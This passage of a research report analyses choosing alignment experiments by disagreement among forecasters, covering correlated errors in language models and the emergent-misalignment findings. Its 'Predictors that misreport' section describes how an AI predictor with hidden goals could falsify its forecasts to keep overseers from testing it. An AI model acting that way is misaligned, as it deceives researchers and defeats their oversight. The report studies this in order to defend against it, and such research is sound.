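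Guo also tested the rule on real classifiers, in a set-up that resembles an alignment experiment. He trained simple models to recognise handwritten digits and planted two shortcuts in the data, extra features that a model could use instead of the image. Six versions of the data differed in the strength of the shortcuts and the digit signal. The program had to identify which version a model was trained on, using seven interventions that flipped, randomised or removed a shortcut, or scrambled the image. One rival rule chose the intervention with the highest predicted model score, as a research agent might if its only goal were a better benchmark result.

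| Rule | Correct after one intervention | After two | After four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected score | 62.0% | 90.7% | 97.3% |
| Random choice | 82.9% | 94.9% | 99.5% |
| Highest variance | 88.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Expected information gain | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |

Choosing by expected score was worse than choosing at random, probably because a model keeps a high score when an intervention leaves intact most of what the model relies on. All six versions then score well, and the result can't be used to distinguish them. The variance rule beat random choice by only five or six points, probably because a random pick from just seven interventions is often good.

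In all of these tests, the true explanation was on the list. The errors Guo added made the forecasts wrong but never removed that explanation, and he acknowledges that the program cannot recover if it is missing.

### When no hypothesis is right

*Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, a 2022 preprint by Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman, simulates groups of five or ten scientists who study an artificial world. *Collective Intelligence* published a version in February 2026. The artificial world consists of points with 20 or 100 dimensions, grouped into 2, 10 or 30 clusters. A point could be an animal, with dimensions for its height, weight and memory score. To run an experiment, a scientist sets the value of one dimension, and the simulation draws the other values from the points that fit. A theory is a small neural network that compresses each observation into three or six numbers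 and then approximately reconstructs the observation from them. Each group collects 300 observations.

To choose by disagreement, two scientists pool their data and rank the observations by how differently their theories reconstruct them. One of them picks an observation, usually from near the top of the ranking, and runs a new experiment in which one dimension has nearly the same value as in that observation. Other groups run experiments near observations that their theory explains well (confirmation) or badly (falsification), or as far as possible from anything they have already seen (novelty). All these groups start with random observations and still choose at random 10% of the time.

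Dubova and colleagues measured each theory's error on the data its group had collected, and again on 10,000 new points drawn from the whole world. The preprint's first experiment consisted of 9,060 simulations. The table shows how much higher or lower the squared error was than with random choice, after adjusting for the other settings.

| Strategy | Error on the group's own data | Error on the whole world |
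|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | −433 | +1,228 |
| Disagreement | −405 | +667 |
| Falsification | −276 | +657 |
| Novelty | +158 | +262 |

Groups that chose by disagreement explained their own data better than groups that chose at random, but they explained the world worse. The observations collected by the disagreement groups were less varied and so easier to compress. Real scientists would have trouble noticing this problem, because they can see only how well a theory fits the data they have.

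This is more than ordinary overfitting, in which a theory fits quirks of its data. Among groups using the same strategy, those whose theories fit their own data better also tended to describe the world better. Fit was therefore a reasonable way to compare groups with the same strategy, but comparing strategies by fit led to the wrong choice.

Dubova and colleagues ran another 8,906 simulations to test whether disagreement works better when the scientists don't start with random theories. They first trained each scientist on 10, 50 or 100 random observations. The ranking of the strategies stayed the same, and groups that then switched to disagreement fell steadily further behind groups that continued to choose at random.

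A network that keeps only six numbers generally cannot reconstruct points that vary in 20 dimensions, so better training could not make these theories true. Each theory is a compromise. Which compromise fits best depends on the observations, and so on how the scientists chose them.

*An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research* (Musslick, Hewson and colleagues, 2023) looked for the same effect in a more realistic setting, replacing the artificial world with four established models of human cognition as simulated participants. One sorted objects into categories, one chose between lotteries, one switched between tasks, and one did the Stroop task, which requires naming the ink colour of a printed colour word. The program used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a choice, to predict each participant's responses. It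 began with ten experimental conditions and added ten more in each of 50 rounds. There were 20 runs for each combination of participant and strategy, or 400 in total.

The committee had two members, a regression that allowed the experimental factors to interact and one that did not. The disagreement rule picked the conditions for which their predictions differed most. The final test covered every allowed condition. The table shows changes relative to random choice, and its last column compares the variance of the responses collected under disagreement with that under random choice.

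| Simulated participant | Squared error with random choice | Change with disagreement | Change with falsification | Variance of responses under disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object categories | 0.074 | +39% | +25% | 8% |
| Lotteries | 0.395 | +1% | −2% | 8% |
| Stroop task | 0.231 | +4% | +4% | 29% |
| Task switching | 0.047 | +37% | +23% | 12% |

Disagreement was significantly worse than random choice for all four participants, though only slightly worse for two. Falsification, which picked the conditions where a separate network predicted the regression's largest errors, was significantly better than random choice for the lotteries and worse for the rest. For task switching, predictions got worse under both rules as the program collected more data.

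Musslick and colleagues attribute these failures to narrow sampling, and their plots show that the conditions chosen by disagreement and falsification occupy small parts of the available space. Their statistical evidence is weaker. They take a correlation of 0.51 between the final error and the variance of the collected responses as a sign that varied data helped, but a positive correlation means that the error was higher where the variance was higher. The correlation probably arises because they pooled the four participants, and the lottery participant has both the largest errors and the most variable responses. Another rule, which picked the conditions where the regression was least certain, also collected responses with very little variance, yet it was significantly worse than random choice only for the Stroop task.

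The errors are also surprisingly large. Always predicting a participant's average response would give a squared error equal to the variance of the responses. In the randomly chosen data, that variance was about 0.20 for the lotteries, but the regression's reported error was 0.39. The error was about twice the variance for the other three participants too. Either the regressions fitted very badly or the reported error is not quite what the paper describes. Either way, the study is weak evidence about what would happen with a reasonably good model.

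### How a wrong set of hypotheses narrows its own data

Theory predicts both successes and failures of this kind. As data accumulate, Bayes' rule moves the weight to the hypothesis whose forecasts diverge least from the truth, on average over the experiments that researchers actually ran. For hypothesis $i$, that average is

$$\sum_x q(x)\,D\big(p^*(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_i(y\mid x)\big)$$

where $q(x)$ is the share of experiments of type $x$, $p^*$ is the true probability of each result, $p_i$ is the hypothesis's forecast and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

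If one hypothesis is exactly right, its divergence is zero for every type of experiment. It wins whatever the shares are, provided that the experiments can distinguish it from the others, and a good selection rule only makes it win sooner. Under misspecification, no hypothesis has a divergence of zero everywhere, so the winner can depend on the shares. A disagreement rule sets the shares by comparing the hypotheses with one another, which may have little to do with where they are wrong.

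For example, two theories might forecast how often a model misbehaves in coding tasks and in conversations:

| | True rate | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 45% | 60% | 20% |
| Conversations | 10% | 40% | 10% |

With equal weights, the disagreement is 0.12 bits for a coding task and 0.09 bits for a conversation. Coding tasks score higher however the weights change, so the rule never picks a conversation. Theory 1 is closer to the truth on coding tasks, so after fifty of them the odds are typically nearly 300 to 1 in its favour. The researchers would then be confident in a theory that overstates the rate in conversations by a factor of four. If half of the fifty experiments were conversations, the odds would typically be about 17 to 1 in favour of Theory 2, which has smaller errors overall.

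In that example, a careful researcher might still notice that Theory 1 forecast 60% and the observed rate was 45%. Sometimes the data contain no such sign of a problem. Suppose researchers want to know how a model's rate of misbehaviour depends on conversation length. The true rate is zero for the shortest and longest conversations and rises along a smooth curve to 40% for those of medium length, but every hypothesis on the committee is a straight line.

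1. Straight lines differ most at the ends of a range, so the rule tests the shortest conversations and then the longest.
2. Both tests find no misbehaviour. The only straight line that fits is flat at zero.
3. Measurement error leaves some small disagreement, which is again greatest at the ends, so the rule returns there.
4. The hypotheses now agree that the rate in the middle is zero. The score there is as low as anywhere, and the rule never tests it.

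The winning line fits the collected data perfectly, but its typical (root-mean-square) error over the whole range is 29 percentage points. If the researchers had chosen lengths at random, the best line would have been flat at 27%. It would have fitted their data worse, but its typical error would have been 12 points both on those data and over the whole range. Dubova and colleagues found this pattern.

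The same rule works if the committee also includes curves. After the tests at both ends, the curves that still fit differ most in the middle, so the rule selects a test there next, which reveals the misbehaviour. With noisy measurements, the tests are eventually divided about equally among the two ends and the middle. Random choice would need about 25% more tests to estimate the curve equally well. By contrast, the straight line's average squared error is six times as large when tests are chosen by disagreement as when they are chosen at random. In this small problem, researchers therefore stand to lose much more from a bad set of hypotheses than they gain from a good one. The potential gain is larger when informative experiments are rare, as they were for ATLAS.

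Statisticians have studied this problem for years. Dubova and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Sloman and others on the robustness of Bayesian designs to "active learning bias". Éltető and colleagues describe solving this problem as an open challenge, and they quote a review in which Rainforth and others write that "experiment design is only ever as good as the underlying model".

### What explains the conflicting results

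The four studies differ in several respects at once:

| | Could a hypothesis match the truth? | Committee | How the rule chose | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Éltető and colleagues | Yes | Networks of varying complexity, retrained each cycle | Searched for new designs | New kinds of game, and the agent's structure |
| Guo | Yes | Five fixed explanations | Took the best of ten experiments | Naming the right explanation |
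| Dubova and colleagues | No | Small networks of one type | Sampled near old observations | Points from the whole world |
| Musslick and colleagues | Only roughly | Two regressions | Took the best of all allowed conditions | All allowed conditions |

The simulated scientists in Dubova and colleagues' study compared how their theories reconstructed observations they already had, not what the theories forecast for a new experiment. They then looked near those observations. This is a poor version of selection by disagreement, and it partly causes the narrow sampling that the study found. But searching more widely doesn't fully solve the problem. When Musslick's group let the disagreement rule choose from every allowed condition, it still did worse than random choice.

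Their committee may have been part of the problem. The two regressions differed only in whether factors could interact, so their disagreement could not reveal other errors they shared. The program also chose ten conditions per round, which were probably very similar if it simply took the ten highest-scoring ones. But a more varied committee does not guarantee better results. In simulations by Dubova and colleagues, groups whose members held more varied theories ended up with higher errors.

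Both unfavourable studies also used a final test that favours random choice, because it covered the whole range of possibilities and random choice collects data from across that range. ATLAS provides some evidence that such an advantage is not decisive. Besides random tables, Éltető and colleagues tried a standard laboratory design, in which the chance that an option gives a reward drifts up and down during the experiment. Their final prediction test used games of the same kind, which favoured the laboratory design. Yet ATLAS did about as well for the Q-learner. For the actor-critic, it recovered the correct structure within 100 experiments, while the laboratory design had not done so after 1,000.

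The best available explanation is therefore whether the hypotheses could match the truth, which fits all four studies and is what the theory predicts. But the studies cannot establish this, because they differ in many ways and none varied this factor alone. Dubova and colleagues varied the complexity of the world and the size of the theories, but even their largest theories were too small for their simplest worlds. A more direct test would be to run ATLAS with networks too simple to represent the agent and see whether its advantage over random tables disappears.

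Like Guo's program, alignment researchers choose from a list of experiments, and if the list is long, random choice will often miss the informative ones. But their theories of how language models behave are rough and incomplete, more like those of the simulated scientists. Guo's results suggest that a theory can make fairly large errors and still be useful, as long as it is closer to the truth than its rivals on most of the experiments. Choosing by disagreement is riskiest when every theory leaves out something important. Including some randomly chosen experiments limits the damage, because random choice doesn't steer away from the places where the theories are wrong.

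### Objections to random choice

In *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2022) responds to the preprint by Dubova and colleagues and finds its main point plausible. She thinks design principles in her own field, data visualisation, depend too heavily on a narrow class of experiments. But she doubts that anyone can choose experiments without theory, because a researcher who draws them at random first has to define what to draw from, and that requires a view about what matters.

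Readers also raised objections in the comments. One argued that scientists want useful accuracy, so a simple explanation of an important pattern can be worth more than a slightly better description of everything. Another objected to treating the world as a fixed distribution with known dimensions, because much of science is discovering which dimensions matter. This reader also thought the simulation misrepresents falsification. A scientist trying to refute a theory works out what would contradict it, which may be very different from any earlier experiment, but the simulated scientists looked near observations they already had. The same objection applies to the simulation's version of disagreement.

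Another commenter compared the question to searching a large space by computer. Guided search is normally much faster than random search but can get stuck in one region, and the usual solution is to run several searches from different starting points. On this view, random experiments should do better only when a popular theory is stuck and its rivals get no support. The commenter thought this could be quite common.

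Dubova replied that she and her co-authors had expected falsification and crucial experiments to do best. When they did not, the team ran many more simulations and found no setting in which theory-guided scientists did better than those who chose experiments at random. She added that the usual strategies had only ever been supported by verbal arguments. She agreed that perfectly theory-free experimentation is probably impossible, but doubted that perfect falsification is possible either. Her reply does not fully answer the objection about falsification, since all of those settings used the same type of simulation. The later study by Musslick's group, which she co-authored, included one case where falsification did best.

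One reader gave an example from economics in which random choice solved a problem. About twenty years earlier, researchers had disagreed about whether Nash equilibrium, a standard solution concept in game theory, predicts how people play. Each side ran experiments that supported its view, which was possible because there are countless games to choose from. The dispute led researchers to propose testing the theory on randomly selected games.

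As a compromise, Jessica suggests defining the range of cases that a theory should cover and then sampling from it. In her example, which comes from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, a study of overconfidence might ask whether Rome or New York is further south. This question misleads people because Rome is warmer but further north. A fairer study would draw pairs from all the large cities in the world. Alignment researchers could similarly list the relevant kinds of task, user and instruction and test a model on random combinations of them, so that the results don't depend on a few striking scenarios.

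Even Dubova considers it too early for human scientists to replace designed experiments with random ones, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method*, a news item about the 2026 article. She warns that researchers can become increasingly confident in a strategy while learning little about the world.

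## When all the predictors agree and are wrong

When predictors disagree, at least one of them must be wrong by some minimum amount, but their agreement doesn't limit how wrong they can be. If two people give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. If they give the same answer, they may both be right or both be wrong. Probabilities work similarly. If two predictors give a result probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, at least one of them is off by 0.3 or more, whatever the true probability is. If both give 0.1, they could be exactly right or off by as much as 0.9.

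### The error that the spread leaves out

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, put this asymmetry into an equation. Suppose that predictor $i$ forecasts a number $v_i$ and has weight $w_i$, that the weights sum to 1, and that the true value is $f$. The committee's forecast is the weighted average $V=\sum_i w_i v_i$. Each predictor's error has two parts, its distance from the committee and the committee's distance from the truth:

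$$v_i-f=(v_i-V)+(V-f)$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over the predictors gives

$$\sum_i w_i(v_i-f)^2=\sum_i w_i(v_i-V)^2+(V-f)^2+2(V-f)\sum_i w_i(v_i-V)$$

The last sum is zero, because $V$ is the average of the forecasts. What remains can be rearranged as

$$(V-f)^2=\sum_i w_i(v_i-f)^2-\sum_i w_i(v_i-V)^2$$

The committee's error equals the average error of its members minus their spread, which is the variance that earlier sections used as a measure of disagreement. Since the committee's error cannot be negative, the average error is always at least as large as the spread. But the formula for the spread does not contain $f$, so the spread puts no limit on the committee's error.

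For example, three equally weighted predictors forecast that 4%, 5% and 6% of a model's answers will be misaligned, and the true rate is 10%. Their squared errors are 36, 25 and 16, an average of 25.67. The committee's forecast is 5%, and the spread around it is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. The equation gives 25 = 25.67 − 0.67, so the spread accounts for less than 3% of the average error. If the true rate had been 5%, the committee would have been right and the spread would have been the same, so researchers who have only the forecasts cannot tell the two cases apart.

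Krogh and Vedelsby still recommended choosing new data by spread, and it worked in their test. Five small neural networks learned a simple step-shaped curve, one new example at a time. Choosing the example with the largest spread from 800 random candidates each time led to significantly lower error than choosing examples at random, and the results varied less between runs. The networks were flexible enough to approximate the curve, so they probably went wrong in different ways wherever they lacked data. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that the members of a strongly biased committee instead compute similar functions and agree even far from their training data, so the spread is small and averaging barely reduces the error.

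### How many predictors a committee is worth

If predictors tend to make the same errors, adding more of them provides less information than their number suggests. Suppose that each of $n$ predictors has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\big[n\sigma^2+n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2\big]=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

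The average of $m$ independent predictors would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. The two are equal when

$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

which is the effective number of independent predictors. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula for yes-or-no answers.

Five predictors with a correlation of 0.6 have an effective number of 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5. A hundred such predictors would have an effective number of 1.66, and adding more could never raise it above $1/\rho=1.67$. A correlation near 0.6 is realistic. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates a correlation of about 0.52 among five language models that classified software packages, which gives them an effective number of about 1.6.

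The formula assumes that the predictors have equal weights and similar error variances. If the correlations between pairs differ, $\rho$ is their average, but equal weights may be a poor choice. For example, the formula gives an effective number of 1.2 for a committee of nine copies of one model and one unrelated model. Giving half the weight to the nine copies together and half to the unrelated model raises the effective number to 2.

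A more serious limitation is that correlation measures how errors vary from one question to the next, so it misses an error that is the same on every question. Suppose that every predictor understates every misalignment rate by 5 percentage points and that their remaining errors are independent. The correlation is zero and the formula counts them all as independent, but averaging any number of them doesn't remove the 5-point error.

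Noisy results make predictors look more alike than they are. If three predictors correctly give a rare event a probability of 0.1 and it happens, all three miss in the same direction, though none of them misjudged the probability. This partly explains why all five AI models that Bansal and colleagues tested understated the largest effects. To measure shared misjudgement, researchers should compare forecasts with how often the event happens over many runs.

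The effective number also does not determine how often a unanimous committee is wrong. Suppose that five predictors are each right about 80% of the time on yes-or-no results. If their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is wrong about 0.1% of the time. Suppose instead that on 60% of questions all five rely on the same consideration and so give the same answer, while on the rest they answer independently. The correlation between any two predictors' errors is then 0.6, and a unanimous answer is wrong 16% of the time, compared with 20% for a single predictor. The same correlation, and so the same effective number, could arise because some questions are harder for everyone. In a standard model of that kind, a unanimous answer is wrong about 11% of the time.

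### Programs written independently

Engineers had a practical reason to find out whether people who work independently make independent errors. In a method called N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's output. Some engineers also proposed an easy way to test such programs, which was to run two versions on a very large number of inputs and assume that the output was correct wherever the two agreed. This test misses any error that both versions make, just as selecting experiments by disagreement misses any error that all the predictors make.

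For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of another program that had already passed several million tests. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1% of inputs.

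Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126. One pair of programs, from different universities, failed together on 325 inputs, compared with about two expected under independence. Roughly half of the faults involved at least two programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because a computer stores numbers with limited precision.

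Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also suggest that compilers and tests may catch individual slips more easily than common misconceptions. If so, careful checking would raise the proportion of errors that are shared. The same could happen if researchers review forecasts before comparing them, because a reviewer who holds the common view will question the unusual forecasts first.

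But no more than eight of the 27 programs ever failed on the same input, so comparing all their outputs would have exposed every failure. The errors were strongly correlated, but the set of programs was large and varied enough that at least some were always correct. Comparing only two programs would have offered much less protection. The experiment tested versions of one small program, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for others.

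### Language models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They used published answers from two leaderboards. On the first, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On the second, which covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

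More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies. On the first leaderboard, agreement between two models was about 2 percentage points higher if they had the same developer, and about 5 points higher for each standard deviation of added accuracy in either model. Researchers who pick the best model from each company would therefore get a less varied committee than the list of companies suggests.

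Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this. Their measure is

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models of the same accuracy would. For example, two independent models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on about 81% of them. If they actually agree on 90%, $\kappa$ is 0.46.

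Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group from other developers. On both benchmarks they used, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The analysis covers only multiple-choice questions, so it may miss differences in models' free-text answers.

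Newer models show the same pattern. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. A method that does not assume equal correlations gave 2.16. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The human majority may be debatable on some of these items. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was right 91% of the time.

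Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested some of the strongest models of mid-2026 as judges that pick the better of two answers. The table gives the results on 400 pairs.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Average error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
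| The same three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Among the six strong models, the average correlation was 0.42 for two models from different companies and 0.40 for two Gemini models. Adding the five small models doubled the effective number of judges, but the majority vote of all eleven was less accurate than that of the best three. A high effective number therefore does not guarantee an accurate majority vote. A predictor that answers at random raises the effective number without adding information, because its errors are uncorrelated with those of the other predictors.

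Shared errors do more harm to a majority vote than to a rule that flags disagreement. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and the majority was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so a rule that flagged every question with any disagreement would have missed errors on only 1.6% of them. It would also have flagged many questions that the majority had answered correctly. A lone dissenter produces a low disagreement score, so a small budget might still not cover the questions that only one model got right.

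Unanimous answers are wrong much more often on hard questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examines medical questions on which eight AI-generated candidate answers all agree. On three ordinary question sets, 13% to 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On a set at the limit of expert knowledge, the eight answers still agreed on 29% of questions, and 79% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

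All these studies used questions with accepted answers, and forecasting an experiment is a different task. But alignment researchers most want to run experiments whose results nobody knows, so these experiments probably resemble the hard medical questions more than the ordinary ones.

### The case of emergent misalignment

Alignment research has at least one well-documented surprise, the emergent misalignment that Betley's group reported in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the group fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and also fine-tuned an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The retrained GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model, according to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían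 ser esclavizados por la IA*. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes an exchange in which a researcher asked for three philosophical thoughts and the model replied that AIs should rule the world.

Before publishing, the group surveyed researchers who did not know the results. Owain Evans, a member of the group, later told a reader who thought the finding was obvious that these researchers had not expected it. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary that quotes the exchange, argues that most people who claimed to have expected the result were misremembering. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording forecasts before an experiment.

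Evans's remark that researchers did not expect the result does not show how much their answers differed, which determines whether a disagreement rule would have picked the experiment. Suppose ten researchers gave the result an average probability of 0.1. If each gave 0.1, the disagreement score is zero. If nine gave 0.02 and one gave 0.82, the average is still 0.1, but the score is 0.27 bits, more than ten times that of the near tie in the earlier example. The remark would be true in both cases, but in the second, the single confident dissenter would have been enough to move the experiment well up the list.

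The survey also took place after the experiment, when the group knew which question to ask. Someone planning to fine-tune a model on insecure code might have asked for forecasts only about how secure its own code would be. The predictors could then have disagreed widely about that without considering what the model would say about philosophy.

Later work makes it less clear how wrong a sceptical forecast would have been. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a study of open-weight models that found misalignment rates well below 1%, though still about ten times the rate without the fine-tuning. A forecaster who expected very little broad misalignment in models like those would have been nearly right. The surveyed researchers may therefore have been wrong mainly about large models such as GPT-4o, and much less about fine-tuning in general.

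A newer result would probably have surprised many people who had accepted the first one. The effect had not appeared when the training data gave a harmless reason for the insecure code, which suggested that apparent bad intent caused it. *Position* (2026), which argues that misalignment research needs stronger evidence, describes fine-tuning on preferences with no malicious content. Of the coherent answers, 5.9% counted as misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% did after training on a preference for scatological answers. The paper compares these rates with the 4.0% that another study found after training on insecure code. Rates this low depend heavily on the AI judge and on how often the models gave such answers before fine-tuning. If the rates hold up, a committee that attributed the effect to malicious examples would have agreed on a wrong forecast for this experiment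 too.

Asking today's AI models about emergent misalignment can't show whether they would have predicted it, because they were probably trained on text about it. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which tries to predict misalignment from training data, also gives its AI judge a list of known drivers of the effect, such as whether the data teach a coherent misaligned character. This should help with new datasets of a familiar kind, but it also gives every predictor the same theory, so they may all miss the next effect that the theory doesn't cover.

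### Shared evidence

Predictors that learned from the same material can pick up the same mistakes. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four language models from different developers about 300 writing systems and collected 12,000 answers. The models' answers deviated from the expected rates in almost the same directions and by almost the same amounts. The paper attributes this to the web text that all four models trained on.

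Shared training text is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The small open-weight models in the study by Hossain and colleagues presumably also learned from the web, but their errors had an average correlation of only 0.07 with those of the strong models. Models may become more alike as they get better at learning what the text contains, including its errors. Hossain and colleagues do not claim to know the cause, but they did test whether a common form of fine-tuning was responsible. It slightly reduced the correlation in three small models.

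Predictors can also share a convention. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines six science problems on which four models agreed with each other but not with the answer key. The models were wrong on four of them. In one, all four models gave energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram. In another, they all set up a rotation problem the same way and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. A more precise question would have prevented the first error but not the second.

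More diverse predictors should help with errors of this kind if they have different evidence. Giving the same model a different prompt or role name is unlikely to be enough. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, judges with different prompt styles shared about as many errors as judges with the same style. Adding a second copy of a model, trained from a different random start, raised the effective number by only 0.11. Someone who has seen unpublished results, or who works in a field where similar effects are common, may contribute more than another leading language model.

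*Unanimously Wrong* provides some evidence that new information is better than instructions to disagree at overturning wrong unanimous answers. Telling the model to play devil's advocate overturned none of 746 unanimous answers. Giving it retrieved documents with arguments against the answer overturned between 14% and 27% of the wrong ones and only 3% to 6% of the right ones. A change is therefore a reason to doubt the original answer, but most of the wrong answers did not change.

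### A hypothesis that nobody has thought of

The predictors may also all be wrong because no one has thought of the right explanation. The philosopher Kyle Stanford called this the problem of unconceived alternatives in his book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if they have thought of all the serious ones. Stanford argues that past scientists repeatedly overlooked theories that fitted their evidence equally well and that later scientists accepted, so present scientists are probably overlooking some too.

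As with query by committee, experimental results can correct a prior that gives the right theory too low a probability, but not a prior that omits it. If the right theory is missing, the committee's forecasts agree wherever the listed theories agree, even where the right theory predicts something different.

Adding predictors helps only if one of them suggests the right explanation, which the others missed. People from other fields sometimes do, and a language model might if researchers ask it for new explanations as well as forecasts. A hundred new predictors choosing among the same theories would not help, even if their errors were independent, because averaging their forecasts would only give a more precise estimate of what those theories imply.

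A surprising result can reveal that the list of theories is missing one. If every theory on the list gave a result a probability of 0.01 and it happens, either something unlikely has occurred or all the theories are wrong. Researchers who only apply Bayes' rule will miss this warning, because the rule compares the theories with one another and here leaves their weights unchanged. To notice it, they need to check the probability that the committee as a whole gave to the result. They also need to have run the experiment, which a disagreement rule would have ranked last. This is the reason for random audits of experiments on which the predictors agree.

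### Predictors that misreport

So far, this report has assumed that predictors report what they believe. But a predictor that knows how researchers use its forecasts might give false ones to influence which experiments they run. A developer might do this to keep outsiders from testing its model, a researcher to protect a favourite theory, or an AI model with unintended goals to prevent an experiment that would expose them.

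Suppose that two honest predictors give a probability of 0.1 that a test will find dangerous behaviour, while a third has private information that puts the probability at 0.9. If the third predictor honestly reports 0.9, the disagreement is 0.48 bits and researchers would probably run the test. If it reports 0.1 instead, the disagreement is zero and the test goes to the bottom of the list.

Rewarding accuracy does not prevent this, because researchers can score a forecast only if they run the experiment, and a false forecast that agrees with the others keeps them from running it. A false dissent is riskier for the predictor. If the third predictor believes 0.1 like the others but reports 0.9 to waste the budget, researchers will run the experiment. If it finds nothing, as is likely, Bayes' rule cuts the third predictor's weight to a ninth of either of the others'.

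More predictors help here if at least one of them has the same information and no reason to hide it. Its forecast restores the disagreement whatever the dishonest predictor says, so a dishonest predictor can suppress an experiment only if no other predictor has noticed its importance. Copies of the same model offer little protection because they probably have the same goals, and predictors from different developers would not help if they all wanted to avoid the same experiment. Researchers can also keep predictors from learning how their forecasts will be used, although a capable model may guess. Bengio and his co-authors address the motive to misreport by proposing never to reward a predictor for the effects of its answers.

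## Uses in alignment research so far

An initial, non-exhaustive search found no published programme that chooses alignment experiments by disagreement among predictors and compares the results with those of another method, though one may exist. Alignment researchers have used parts of the idea. They have compared the behaviour of different models to find gaps in written rules, and used disagreement among neural networks to decide which questions to ask human raters. They have also let AI agents propose and run their own experiments, but these agents aim for high scores and don't use disagreement to choose experiments.

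### Gaps in the rules for models

A model spec is a document that sets out how a developer's models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for situations in which such a document contradicts itself or gives no clear answer. They started from 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, an AI model wrote a user request that forces a choice between the two values. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs, with no caveats. The group also generated versions in which the user already favours one of the values. After removing failed attempts, they had more than 410,000 scenarios.

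Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Claude 4 Opus then wrote a scale for each request, from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and scored all twelve answers on it. Each request involves two values, so the scores give two standard deviations, and the disagreement score is the larger one.

Zhang and colleagues treated a score of 1.5 or more as high. Six models at 1 and six at 4 would score exactly 1.5. If eleven models agree exactly, the score is high only when they are at one end of the scale and the twelfth is at the other. They therefore searched separately for answers at least 4 points away from those of nine or more other models. They found Grok 4 telling an undecided voter which presidential candidate to choose, and several Claude models refusing to write a comforting letter in the voice of the user's dead father.

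The group checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's spec to test whether disagreement points to faults in the rules. Three AI judges voted on whether each answer complied. The table shows how often the majority flagged answers as violations or as ambiguous, in samples of 1,000 scenarios.

| Scenarios | At least one answer flagged | All five answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
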